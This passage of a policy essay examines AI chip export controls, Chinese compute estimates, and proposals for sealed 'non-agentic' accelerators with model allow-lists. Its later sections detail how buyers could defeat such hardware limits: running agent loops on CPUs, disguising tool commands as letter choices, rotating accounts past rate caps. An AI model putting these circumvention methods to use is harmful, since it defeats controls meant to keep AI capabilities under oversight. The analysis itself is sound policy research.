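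Because the figure is in gigawatts, the number of chips depends on how much power each one draws. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* assumes one kilowatt per chip, which gives as many as 1.5 million chips. Including its share of the server, an H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 about 1.8, which would make the total 1.15 million H100s or 830,000 B200s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so 830,000 B200s would equal about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. This is well above Epoch AI's range, although SemiAnalysis's count also includes most of 2026.

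The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is a mismatch in customs records. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade between the two as Taiwan does. The same customs code also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contain AI chips.

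Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would draw some 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years and other routes, and most of the evidence for it is in data that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. Epoch AI's estimate from trade data is lower, with Stewart (2026) reporting in *The Epoch Brief* that $3 billion of chips were smuggled through Malaysia.

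Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of smuggling. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

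Huang did not give a number. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in its *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the hearings' most important purpose was to establish one.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies have?

Smuggled chips are only one part of the supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up chips from every source, in H100-equivalents:

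| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague who worked backward from what China's AI models would need for training and use also arrived at about 2.8 million. The world total was about 20 million, so China had access to roughly a seventh. Counting chips only by where they are physically shipped, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

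Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in the table. Renting was generally legal for most of the period covered, so the rules left the controls' biggest gap open until November 2026. Grunewald estimated that month that smuggled and rented chips together made up almost half of China's AI computing power.

H100-equivalents also understate what Chinese firms can do with some of their hardware. China legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the measure leaves out their fast memory.

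Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. A forecast summarised by TrendForce, a market research firm, puts Huawei's production higher, at two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

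High-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, probably limits Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Huawei's dies a year if it made nothing else. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

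Legal sales of the H200 could have changed this picture quickly. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a February memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites researchers' estimate that the new policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in the year. But a million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than Epoch AI now expects from all of Huawei's 2026 chips, including the weaker ones.

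The estimate described what the rule permitted, but Grunewald puts actual deliveries by November at about 40,000. China's government is one reason for the difference. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, was about three months behind closed models on general tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as each open-weight model on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Its score of 337 matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93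 days earlier. The best closed model by then scored 368.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the parameters in November, and it keeps growing until a better open model appears. It also excludes unreleased American models, which Raschka notes may have reached the same scores earlier.

Other tests give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) compared models on hacking and other security tasks. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters were not yet public, so the date may explain some of the difference from Raschka's figure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of the tasks a model can complete and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

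A model half a year behind can still do damage. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Why a small lag does not show that the controls failed

The effect of the controls is the difference between actual Chinese models and the ones Chinese developers would have built with free access to chips. Nobody can observe those hypothetical models. If Chinese developers would otherwise have matched American models on the day of release, the controls have set them back three months. If they would have been three months behind anyway, for lack of money or experience, the controls have not set them back at all. If they would have been six months ahead, the controls have set them back nine months. Raschka's calculation would give the same result in all three cases.

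Even if the controls hurt Chinese developers, there is reason to expect only a small lag. Matching a result is easier than reaching it first, because the follower can learn from published methods and from the leader's own outputs. The cost of any given level of AI performance also falls quickly. A developer with a fraction of the chips might therefore stay only months behind on test scores, while the shortage limits it in other ways, such as how many customers it can serve. That seems to have happened to Moonshot. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

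DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023 and which Grunewald and Fist rate as only 10 to 30% less capable than the unrestricted version. The models' quality is therefore weak evidence of what a developer could do under the stricter rules that followed. When the models were released around the start of 2025, however, many commentators took their quality as a sign that the controls had failed.

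None of this shows that the controls worked. If defenders of the controls can explain away any lag, however small, they are not relying on the lag as evidence. The behavior of Chinese companies would be better evidence.

### Signs that chips are scarce

Chinese developers say they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A sceptic could answer that such complaints are easy to make and that every AI company wants more chips, including American ones that face no export controls.

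Smuggling and renting are harder to dismiss as evidence that Chinese chips fall short, because they cost money and carry risks. If Chinese chips were good enough, there would be little reason to set up a shell company in Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist also found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. According to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald cites, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from an offshoot of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

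But the same behaviour counts against the controls, since it shows that determined buyers can get chips. The controls are mainly a nuisance if smuggled chips sell for close to the legal price, but they work like a heavy tax if the chips sell for much more. The evidence on prices conflicts. Grunewald and Fist, drawing on reports from 2024, found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Even at the higher price, a well-funded developer could afford to keep buying.

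Smuggled chips may also be hard to maintain. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair one.

Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's models included impressive advances in method, and Patel and colleagues list several Chinese software libraries that now help developers everywhere get more out of their GPUs. This is a drawback of the controls if Chinese developers would otherwise have wasted their chips. But an efficient developer would do better with more chips, and American companies can use the published methods on far larger clusters, so the gains in efficiency probably offset only part of the harm to China.

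### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The longer-term objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market in 2026.

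If American restrictions were the main cause of China's shift to domestic chips, relaxing them should slow that shift, but so far it has not. After the United States reopened sales of the H20 and then the H200, Chinese authorities discouraged or rationed purchases, and Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy does not appear to be altering China's push for its own chips. The Chinese government can evidently protect its chipmakers without American restrictions. The shock of 2022 may have persuaded it to do so, however, in which case selling chips again in 2026 would come too late to test the objection.

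In a subtler version of the argument, Patel and colleagues say it is better for Chinese developers to rent American chips abroad than to go without, because American companies earn the profits, the US government can monitor the chips' use and cut off access almost at once, and China has slightly less reason to use its own accelerators. They would prefer tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. The weakness is that nobody was monitoring the chips very closely. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say.

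How much a protected market helps Huawei also depends on whether it could fill more orders. For now it mostly could not, since it lacks enough memory, partly because of separate controls on memory and chipmaking tools. Extra demand from customers barred from buying US chips can raise Huawei's revenue in 2026, but not its production by much. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. The case that chip controls help Chinese chipmakers is therefore likely to get stronger later in the decade, although Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

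## What is the proposal to sell only non-agentic accelerators?

Non-agentic accelerators would limit what foreign buyers could do with computing power, whereas US export controls limit how much of it they can get. A user writing as "ank" proposed these accelerators in spring 2025, in comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who work on AI safety. The user called the ideas preliminary and asked readers to consider their strongest version. The comments are mostly about replacing every GPU in the world and mention exporting limited chips only briefly.

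### The chip

The author argued that even if every major AI company made its models safe, other people could still misuse agents. Hackers could put them in viruses that steal money, hostile states could use them for propaganda and spying, and armies could use them in drones or to attack infrastructure. An agent might also spread from computer to computer and take over GPUs. One company's safety measures do not make another developer's model safe, but nearly all powerful models need accelerators, and today's GPUs run whatever their owner or an intruder loads.

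The proposed replacement is a sealed GPU that works as follows:

- It runs only models on an allow-list.
- The model runs inside the sealed unit and can return only text or images. It probably has no access to the internet or to other software.
- The chip contacts a server at least every few days to update the list, and stops working if it cannot.
- If someone tampers with the chip, it disables itself.

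The author compares this to Apple's App Store and Nintendo's consoles, which accept only software that Apple or Nintendo has approved. The list would include chatbots, models that predict protein shapes, and other specialised systems. Researchers have studied related mechanisms in much more detail. For example, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes tamper-resistant additions to accelerators for verifying international agreements.

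In one comment, the author would exempt from the ban an agent that a person starts and that runs for less than an hour, because a human can supervise it for that long. The ban would still cover an agent that runs alone for days. This rule would do little to restrain a weapon, since a small drone can find and hit a target in minutes, though it may be sensible for office software.

A buyer could hardly use such a chip to train models, because training requires running parameters that nobody has approved yet and copying them out at the end, and the chip would allow neither. The comments do not cover this limitation, but it would be one of the largest drawbacks for a foreign country, whose companies would depend on models that someone else had built and approved.

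### Replacing the world's GPUs

In the author's wider plan, manufacturers would first update the firmware of existing GPUs (the low-level software stored on the device) with a blacklist of dangerous models, switching to an allow-list if there were too many to list. Then they would sell the sealed chips, and owners would trade in their old GPUs by a deadline. After that, manufacturers would remotely disable the remaining old GPUs, and police could seize them. The author also considered destroying all GPUs, or replacing them with chips that cannot run AI at all, but thought these options went too far.

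The author thinks Nvidia would agree to the proposal because it would make money. Nvidia would sell a new chip to everyone who owned an old one, and it could take a commission of 15 to 30% from developers of paid models, as Apple does with apps. Free models would stay free, but their developers would have to register. Nvidia would also become responsible for what ran on its chips.

The author expected replacement to double Nvidia's business, but each customer would replace an old chip only once. The commission would last longer if customers could not buy unrestricted GPUs elsewhere. To prevent that, the author wanted the rule to bind every GPU maker, perhaps with an international agency running the server. Under that arrangement, it is unclear why Nvidia would receive the commission.

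### The export step

Replacing every GPU would take worldwide cooperation, so the author proposed an export policy that politicians could adopt in the meantime. Governments would require Nvidia and other manufacturers to sell non-agentic GPUs to foreign countries, so that these chips made up a growing share of the world's stock. The author compared this to limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons, likening the GPUs that foreign countries own now to the weapons and non-agentic GPUs to ordinary civilian technology. The national security case is strongest if the exporting country's own armed forces would keep general-purpose accelerators, but the comments do not address whether they would.

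Non-agentic chips could quickly become a large share of the computing power abroad. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, while the world had about 20 million in the spring. If every chip exported since January had been non-agentic, and exports had kept their usual share of sales, these chips would make up roughly half of the computing power outside the United States by the end of the year. But this share is a poor measure of what an army can do, because the other half would still be several million H100-equivalents of general-purpose hardware, and an army could use some of that hardware however small a share of the total it became.

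The nuclear comparison is also common outside the forums. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO says NVIDIA is essentially selling nukes to North Korea*, Dario Amodei compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei was arguing against a sale, whereas ank wanted to sell something safer, so reactor fuel is a closer parallel to ank's proposal. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. Enriching it that far takes an industrial plant, so states can sell reactor fuel without supplying bomb material. The chip proposal needs it to be similarly hard to turn a permitted model into an agent, and it fails if a buyer can do so with a short program on an ordinary computer.

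The author's test was whether Nvidia could sell the chips to North Korea without any risk. The author thought it could if the chips had a self-destruct mechanism, but conceded in the same comment that a state might be able to break the protection. The author added that millions of consumer GPUs would still be safer. That is a reasonable defence of the plan for home computers, but the customer for exported chips may be a state. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, an earlier forum proposal from June 2023, also concedes that no amount of obfuscation can protect hardware forever once an enemy has it, although good design can make the attack laborious.

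North Korea is an unusually hard case because it cannot legally buy American accelerators. Every limited chip sold there would add to its computing power, and if the lock against agentic use failed, the seller would be worse off than before. In a country that now buys general-purpose accelerators, replacing them with limited chips might reduce what the army could do, even if the lock were imperfect. The proposal could therefore fail for North Korea and still be useful elsewhere.

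### The argument in five premises

The author never set the national security argument out in steps. In its strongest form, it needs these premises:

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous military AI depends on accelerators. | What computing hardware do autonomous military systems need? |
| 2. The seller, alone or with allies, controls the supply of accelerators. | Would foreign states buy limited chips, and would the limits last? |
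| 3. A manufacturer can build a chip that refuses to run agents, even when its owner is a hostile state. | Can a chip tell whether it is running an agent? How could a seller limit what a chip does abroad? |
| 4. Foreign buyers will accept the limited chip. | Would foreign states buy limited chips, and would the limits last? |
| 5. Buyers cannot get the missing capability elsewhere. | Would foreign states buy limited chips, and would the limits last? How would selling only limited chips change the military balance? |

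If all five premises are true, foreign armed forces lose autonomous AI. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

In practice the premises are linked, and each can hold in some cases but not others. The first might hold for an agent that plans an army's supply routes but fail for the image recogniser in a drone, so the proposal would restrain planning but not drones. The fourth and fifth work against each other, because the buyers with the best alternatives have the least reason to accept a limited chip. For China, the second and fifth already look doubtful, because Chinese companies smuggle and rent American chips and buy Huawei's, though Huawei's output is still comparatively small.

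### The replies on the EA Forum

One respondent on the EA Forum objected that people have usually found it easy to get around blacklists of software and websites, and expected the same with models. The respondent's more basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe even after its release, let alone before. The author replied that imperfect protection would still be better than none, as with antivirus programs, which combine lists with rules of thumb for spotting suspicious software.

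An allow-list deals with part of this objection. Someone who alters a dangerous model slightly may get it past a blacklist, but an allow-list would block the altered copy along with every other unknown model. But somebody has to judge each model before it can run, and the respondent said nobody could make that judgement.

The author hoped to avoid that difficulty by using models that mathematicians had proved safe. The respondent doubted that anyone could prove an AI system was not malign. The author answered that a language model is only a static file until a GPU runs it. This is true, but it is also true of the models that drive agents, and the chip's purpose is to run such files.

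The respondent also pointed out that a matrix multiplication is the same operation whatever its purpose, and asked how a GPU could detect what the customers who buy it or rent time on it are doing. The author answered that the chip would not need to, because the approved model would be sealed inside it. This is the author's best reply, since checking which model is loaded is much easier than determining the purpose of the chip's calculations. Whether it is enough depends on what the buyer can do with the model's output text, and therefore on whether a chip can detect that it is running an agent. The respondent rejected the author's explanation, and they did not reach agreement.

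The same respondent had been more sympathetic earlier in the thread, writing that much of the plan pointed in the right direction, although several parts were unworkable as described and some of its claims were implausible or false. The respondent said the plan needed discussion with people who knew the technical, regulatory and economic issues.

The author responded with a more ambitious plan, to move all GPUs into clouds run by international scientists. Users would receive only the output, and could earn money by letting others use their share when they did not need it. The author chose clouds because people had broken the locks on iPhones and Nintendo consoles soon after release, whereas Google Docs, a cloud service, had apparently never suffered a major breach.

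Moving the chips into a cloud would make tampering much harder, because customers would never touch the hardware. But it would replace the export proposal with one in which no state owned GPUs, not even the United States, and governments had to agree on who ran the cloud. American companies already do a more modest version of this when they sell foreigners access to closed models over the internet and keep the chips and parameters themselves.

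A reply to the 2023 proposal *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* raises another objection that applies to ank's chip. A chip that has to contact a server will not work in a system kept off the internet for security, such as one holding classified data. It also gives whoever runs the server a kill switch over any infrastructure that depends on the chips. The reply treats both as damage to national security. An exporter might welcome a kill switch over a rival's chips, but the rival would have good reason not to buy them.

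### Tool AI

The author wanted the allow-list to admit the *tool AI* that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends. The term usually means AI that resembles a tool rather than an agent, as in the EA Forum's wiki entry *Tool AI*. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), however, Tegmark applies it to any AI that people can keep under control and use for a particular purpose. He includes self-driving cars, and also today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their technology.

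A reader asked Tegmark about arguments that tool AI is no safer than other kinds. He answered that companies would have to demonstrate control with a quantitative guarantee before releasing a system. He added that he supported a separate treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, so he evidently did not expect the distinction between tools and other AI to keep weapons from being autonomous. The reader then complained that Tegmark's definition would confuse people because it includes agents that someone can control.

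Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, defines tool AI more precisely in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and uses "tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it counts as tool AI, though it still needs regulation. By this standard, a drone that hunts tanks on its own could also count. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark has since used the same three properties.

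Aguirre also wants hardware controls, but where ank's allow-list would name models, his would name the other chips that a chip may connect to, which limits cluster size. He would require chips to get new permission after a metered amount of computation, and would cap any AI system at 10²⁰ operations a second, which he converts to roughly 100,000 H100s. All of these measures limit quantities that a chip can measure without any information about what the computation is for. Aguirre wants the United States and China to agree on limits that bind both, so his plan gives neither army an advantage.

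He also acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This weakness affects ank's proposal more than his own. Another of Tegmark's readers raised a related problem that applies to a model limited to text, which is that people can use a tool to help build something that is not a tool. For example, a chatbot on a sealed chip could write the control software for a drone, and an engineer could then load that software onto an unrestricted processor.

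In a May 2026 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre still argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, supported by legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

### Certificates for models

In August 2026, another forum post independently proposed something close to ank's allow-list. *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* responds to the growing power of open-weight models, which anyone can run without the monitoring that companies apply to closed ones. GPUs would load only models that have a safety certificate, which the post compares to the certificates websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data.

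The proposal acknowledges most of its difficulties. It is not clear who would issue the certificates, or how they would establish that a model is safe. The certificate could instead show only that a model is the developer's original version, so that the GPU would reject copies retrained for malicious purposes. This would also block harmless experiments, so the proposal suggests applying the rule only to models above a certain level of danger.

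The check would go into CUDA, the closed Nvidia software that AI programs use to run on the company's GPUs. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so their owners could not easily avoid the check. Large clusters of older GPUs could still run the models, at greater cost. One reply recommended building the check into the chip instead, and noted that some Nvidia GPUs can already prove to a remote party what software they are running. It also cited an expert's warning that Nvidia's version of this technology has probably had little testing and may contain flaws.

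The author had built a working demonstration on AMD's security hardware and thought that economic incentives and industry agreement were harder problems than the technology. The post does not settle why Nvidia would accept a feature that limits what its customers can run, though the commission that ank suggested is an attempt at an answer.

The comparison with websites works best for the substitute version. A website's certificate helps a browser confirm which site it has reached and encrypt the connection, but a fraudulent shop can have one too. Similarly, a certificate could show which model a GPU was loading, but not what anyone would do with it. That might keep criminals from running altered models, but it would not produce a non-agentic accelerator, because an army could load an unaltered, certified model and build an agent around it.

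## Can a chip tell whether it is running an agent?

An accelerator cannot reliably detect whether it is running an agent, because the software that turns a language model into an agent usually runs on another processor. A sealed chip could check which model its owner has loaded and limit how much text the model produces. But if the model is a capable chatbot, a short program on an ordinary computer can use that text to run an agent.

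### What reaches the accelerator

To run a language model, a computer's central processor (CPU) first copies the model's parameters into the accelerator's memory. It then converts the input text into a list of whole numbers, one for each token, and sends the list to the accelerator with a queue of small programs and the memory addresses of the data those programs use. The accelerator looks up a row of values for each token and passes the rows through the model's layers, mostly by multiplying matrices. This produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

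A chatbot and an agent differ in what happens before the numbers reach the chip and after they leave it. Suppose a model is told that a bridge is closed and asked which road a truck should take. The accelerator does the same multiplications whether a dispatcher typed the question or a program generated it. The answer, "take the northern road", is the same whether the dispatcher reads it or a program forwards it to the truck.

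The rest of an agent runs mostly on the CPU. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), the CPU routes requests, retrieves documents, assembles the prompt, runs tools and checks results, while the GPU only runs the model. Nvidia (2026) describes the same division in a post promoting Vera, a CPU it designed for agents. In another post, Nvidia defines the agent loop as "the work that happens between model calls".

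*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) timed five agentic systems on two machines. A coding agent spent 25 to 38% of its time running code on the CPU of one machine, and up to 65% on the other, where a faster GPU ran the model in less time. A chemistry agent working on large molecules spent 85 to 88% of its time on a tool that ran on the CPU. In some of the designs the paper describes, ordinary Python code chooses each step and uses the model as a "stateless inference engine", which keeps nothing between requests.

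An exporter could try to withhold the CPUs as well, but the agent loop needs very little computing power. Nvidia advertises its Vera CPU as up to 1.8 times faster per core on agent work, so a buyer with ordinary CPUs could still run agents, but more slowly. The loop and the model can also run on one machine. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) describes agents running on a single edge computer, with the tools on the CPU and the language model on a local GPU.

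The chip might still detect indirect signs of an agent. An agent tends to send bursts of requests, each containing the previous one plus a new result, with pauses while tools run. But a person chatting with a model also sends a growing conversation with pauses, and a busy server mixes many users' requests together. An owner who wanted to hide an agent could also add random delays. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that it is probably difficult for one state to classify the work on another well-resourced state's chips from outside measurements such as power use.

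A second model inside the sealed unit could screen the text and block anything that looks like a command to a tool. This would catch careless users, but a careful user could have the program list six possible actions, labelled A to F, and prompt the main model to pick the one a sensible dispatcher would choose. The main model would then output a single letter, which does not look like a command.

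### What a text-only chip allows

Suppose a sealed chip runs one approved language model, has no internet connection and returns only text, at 50 tokens a second. A program on an ordinary computer sends the model a situation report and a goal. The model returns a 20-token instruction, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the report and sends the updated report back. Each instruction takes 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 seconds to write, so the model can direct 9,000 steps an hour.

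This is an upper limit. If the report is 1,000 tokens long and the model has 70 billion parameters, reading the report adds about 0.14 seconds to each step on an H200-class chip, cutting the rate to about 6,700 steps an hour. Tools also take time, and many agents do better when the model reasons in writing before it acts. With 500 tokens of reasoning before each instruction, a step takes more than 10 seconds and the rate falls to about 350 an hour. But the system is an agent at any of these speeds, and the chip still follows its text-only rule. Removing the data connection and showing the answers on a screen would not help much, because a camera and text-recognition software could read them.

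A stricter chip might release one answer a minute, and only after a person approves it. That would cut the 9,000 steps to 60. Someone chatting with the model would hardly notice, since a 500-token answer takes about a minute and a half to read. Other civilian users would notice a great deal:

- A hospital translating 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each would need about a week instead of 28 hours.
- A programmer who expects a suggestion every few seconds would find the chip useless.
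- A data centre that had been serving 200 people at once from one chip could serve only one of them each minute.

The exporter could fix the last problem by applying the cap to each user instead of each chip, but the chip would have to rely on the owner's server to identify the users. The owner could register 150 accounts and rotate requests among them, sending the full history each time. Because the model keeps nothing between requests, any account could continue the task, and the agent could again run at 9,000 steps an hour.

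The cap would also have to cover the length of each answer. In a minute the model can write 3,000 tokens, enough for 150 instructions of 20 tokens, so 60 answers an hour could still contain 9,000 instructions. The model would have to write each batch of 150 before seeing the result of any instruction in it, which is a handicap, but an answer could also be a program that reacts to results. Limiting output to 20 tokens a minute would close this gap, but a 500-token reply would then take 25 minutes.

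Human approval adds little if the approver works for the buyer, or if a machine can press the button. The exporter's own staff could approve answers instead. If each chip produced one answer a minute and each approval took 30 seconds, one person could handle two chips, and 100,000 exported chips would need 50,000 people on duty at any time. Even with genuine human approval, an agent could take 1,440 steps a day at that rate. That could be plenty for planning an army's fuel deliveries, though far too slow for fending off a cyberattack.

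### Measuring agency by behaviour or by degree

If the chip cannot recognise an agent, the exporter might instead test each model beforehand and put only non-agentic ones on the allow-list. This requires a definition of "non-agentic" that applies to a model by itself.

One option is to judge models by how well they handle long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports a widely used measure of this. METR estimates how long human experts need for various software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. An exporter might approve only models with a horizon below, say, ten minutes.

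But METR tests a model together with a *scaffold*, the software that supplies tools and runs the loop, and it chooses a suitable scaffold for each model after some trials. The result applies to that combination, so a buyer who later wrote a better scaffold could get more out of a model that had passed. The horizon also measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than experts on the tasks they complete, so an agent could do several hours of expert work and still qualify for ank's exemption for agents that run less than an hour.

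The measurements are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A legal limit of 24 hours would fall well inside that interval. With a low limit, such as ten minutes, a small difference in ability could move a model across it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes.

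A model's score also depends on the choice of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but when METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful. So a model could look highly agentic in programming and much less so in research. In either field, a low score mainly shows that the model is weak, so a limit on the score would also deny civilians the better models.

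Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, try to separate agency from ability. They propose measuring three properties, each by degree:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks.
- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking a person for guidance.
- *Goal persistence* is how doggedly it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

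Regulators could then set limits for particular industries, and a ceiling that no system may exceed.

The method works on the numbers inside the model. As text passes through a language model, each layer produces a long list of intermediate values. Researchers would record these values while the model worked through situations that call for more or less persistence, for example, and find the direction in which the values shift. A small calculation called a *probe* would then read how far along that direction the model is, and a controller would push it back to the permitted level:

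new values = old values + strength × direction

Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders" and adapt them from earlier work that adjusted a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender and education.

This definition suits a chip best, because the intermediate values pass through the accelerator and the correction is simple arithmetic. It would need an allow-list, since researchers have to fit the probes to each model. It is also still a proposal, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs testing across different agents. The more serious weakness is that the outside program can supply what the slider removes. The program can resend the goal and request another approach if the model gives up easily, or tell the model to use its best judgement if it keeps asking for guidance. The complete system would then be persistent and independent even though the model scored low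 on both.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed idea for a non-agentic model is in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI, and his colleagues. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and *goal-directedness*, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. Each comes in degrees, and they argue that a system lacking even one of the three would avoid most of the risk of people losing control of it.

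The proposed *Scientist AI* would have knowledge but no goals. Given a question and a possible answer, it would return the probability that the answer is true. It would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same result. It could estimate how likely a bridge is to collapse under a truck without preferring either outcome.

Whether a model meets this standard depends on its training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that it never rewards or selects a model for what its answers cause to happen. The model learns only to explain a fixed set of data. They prove a limit on the chance that such training accidentally produces a dangerous model:

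chance of a dangerous model ≤ C × R

Suppose the possible models are grouped, before training starts, by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous model would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small C is that nothing in the training favours those errors.

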